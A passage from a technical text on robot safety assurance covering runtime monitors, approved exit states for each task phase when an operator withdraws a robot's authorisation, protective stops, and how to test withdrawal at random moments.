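Stopping an aircraft, drone or humanoid may not protect anyone, so the assurance argument has to rely on whatever keeps the machine flying or upright. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought on how much of such a system engineers need to verify. One places heavy demands on the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The other makes no assumptions about the backup controller, because the monitor simulates each escape manoeuvre before relying on it. That approach suits a learned backup controller, but the assessor also has to trust the model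 used in the simulation.

The choice also affects what a robot should do when its filter reports a fault. A robot with an uncredited filter can switch it off and carry on with full-size fields. If the fields are smaller because of the filter, the robot has to either stop or slow down and restore the full-size fields before it continues.

### An approved way out of each phase

The layers described so far respond to danger, but a robot may also have to break off a task when nobody is in danger, for example because an operator withdraws its permission to work in an area. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that plants define approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot should end up if it loses its authorisation partway through an action. Stopping midway can itself create risks, so the right exit state depends on the phase of the task.

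For a delivery robot that passes crates to a conveyor, the plan might look like this:

| Phase | Problem with halting on the spot | Approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving along an open aisle | None | Stop in place |
| Passing through a fire door | The door can't close | Drive clear of the door, then stop |
| Moving a crate onto the conveyor | The crate may tip or jam | Finish the transfer slowly, then stop |

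A protective stop should still override this plan. If somebody steps in front of the robot while it is clearing the fire door, it has to stop there.

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed framework for governing robots, makes a similar distinction between withdrawing a robot's authority and physically stopping it. In its example, a robot loses its authorisation while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. The robot slows down, continues under tighter limits and returns the patient to a supported position. The framework keeps an immediate category 0 stop for breaches of hard safety limits, whatever the robot is doing. Such a stop is acceptable for a robot carrying a patient only if its joints hold the patient's weight without power.

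Gill-Lakhowal notes that plants may already have some exits defined by existing schemes such as PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes. Engineers should still check that these cover every phase. Ding and colleagues acknowledge such a gap in their humanoid cell, where stopping the robot while it is handling an object may leave the object in an unknown condition.

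A robot can also do something physically safe that it no longer has permission to do. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) tested this with a simulated excavator whose dumping site closed 2.8 seconds after the excavator received the order to dump. A system that checked permission only when it issued the order let the excavator dump 1.23 cubic metres in the closed site. A system that kept checking detected the closure in the next control cycle and stopped the excavator, which then needed a new authorisation to continue. The simulation paused while the software computed how to stop, so the test doesn't show that a real excavator would have stopped in time.

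Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a robot by withdrawing its authorisation at random moments and checking its response against the approved plan. Plants should also record who approved each exit and how long a withdrawal takes to reach the motors. Random timing alone can miss short phases. If moving a crate takes 8 seconds of a 10-minute round, 50 random tests have about an even chance of never interrupting it. Testing each phase a fixed number of times, at random moments within the phase, avoids this.
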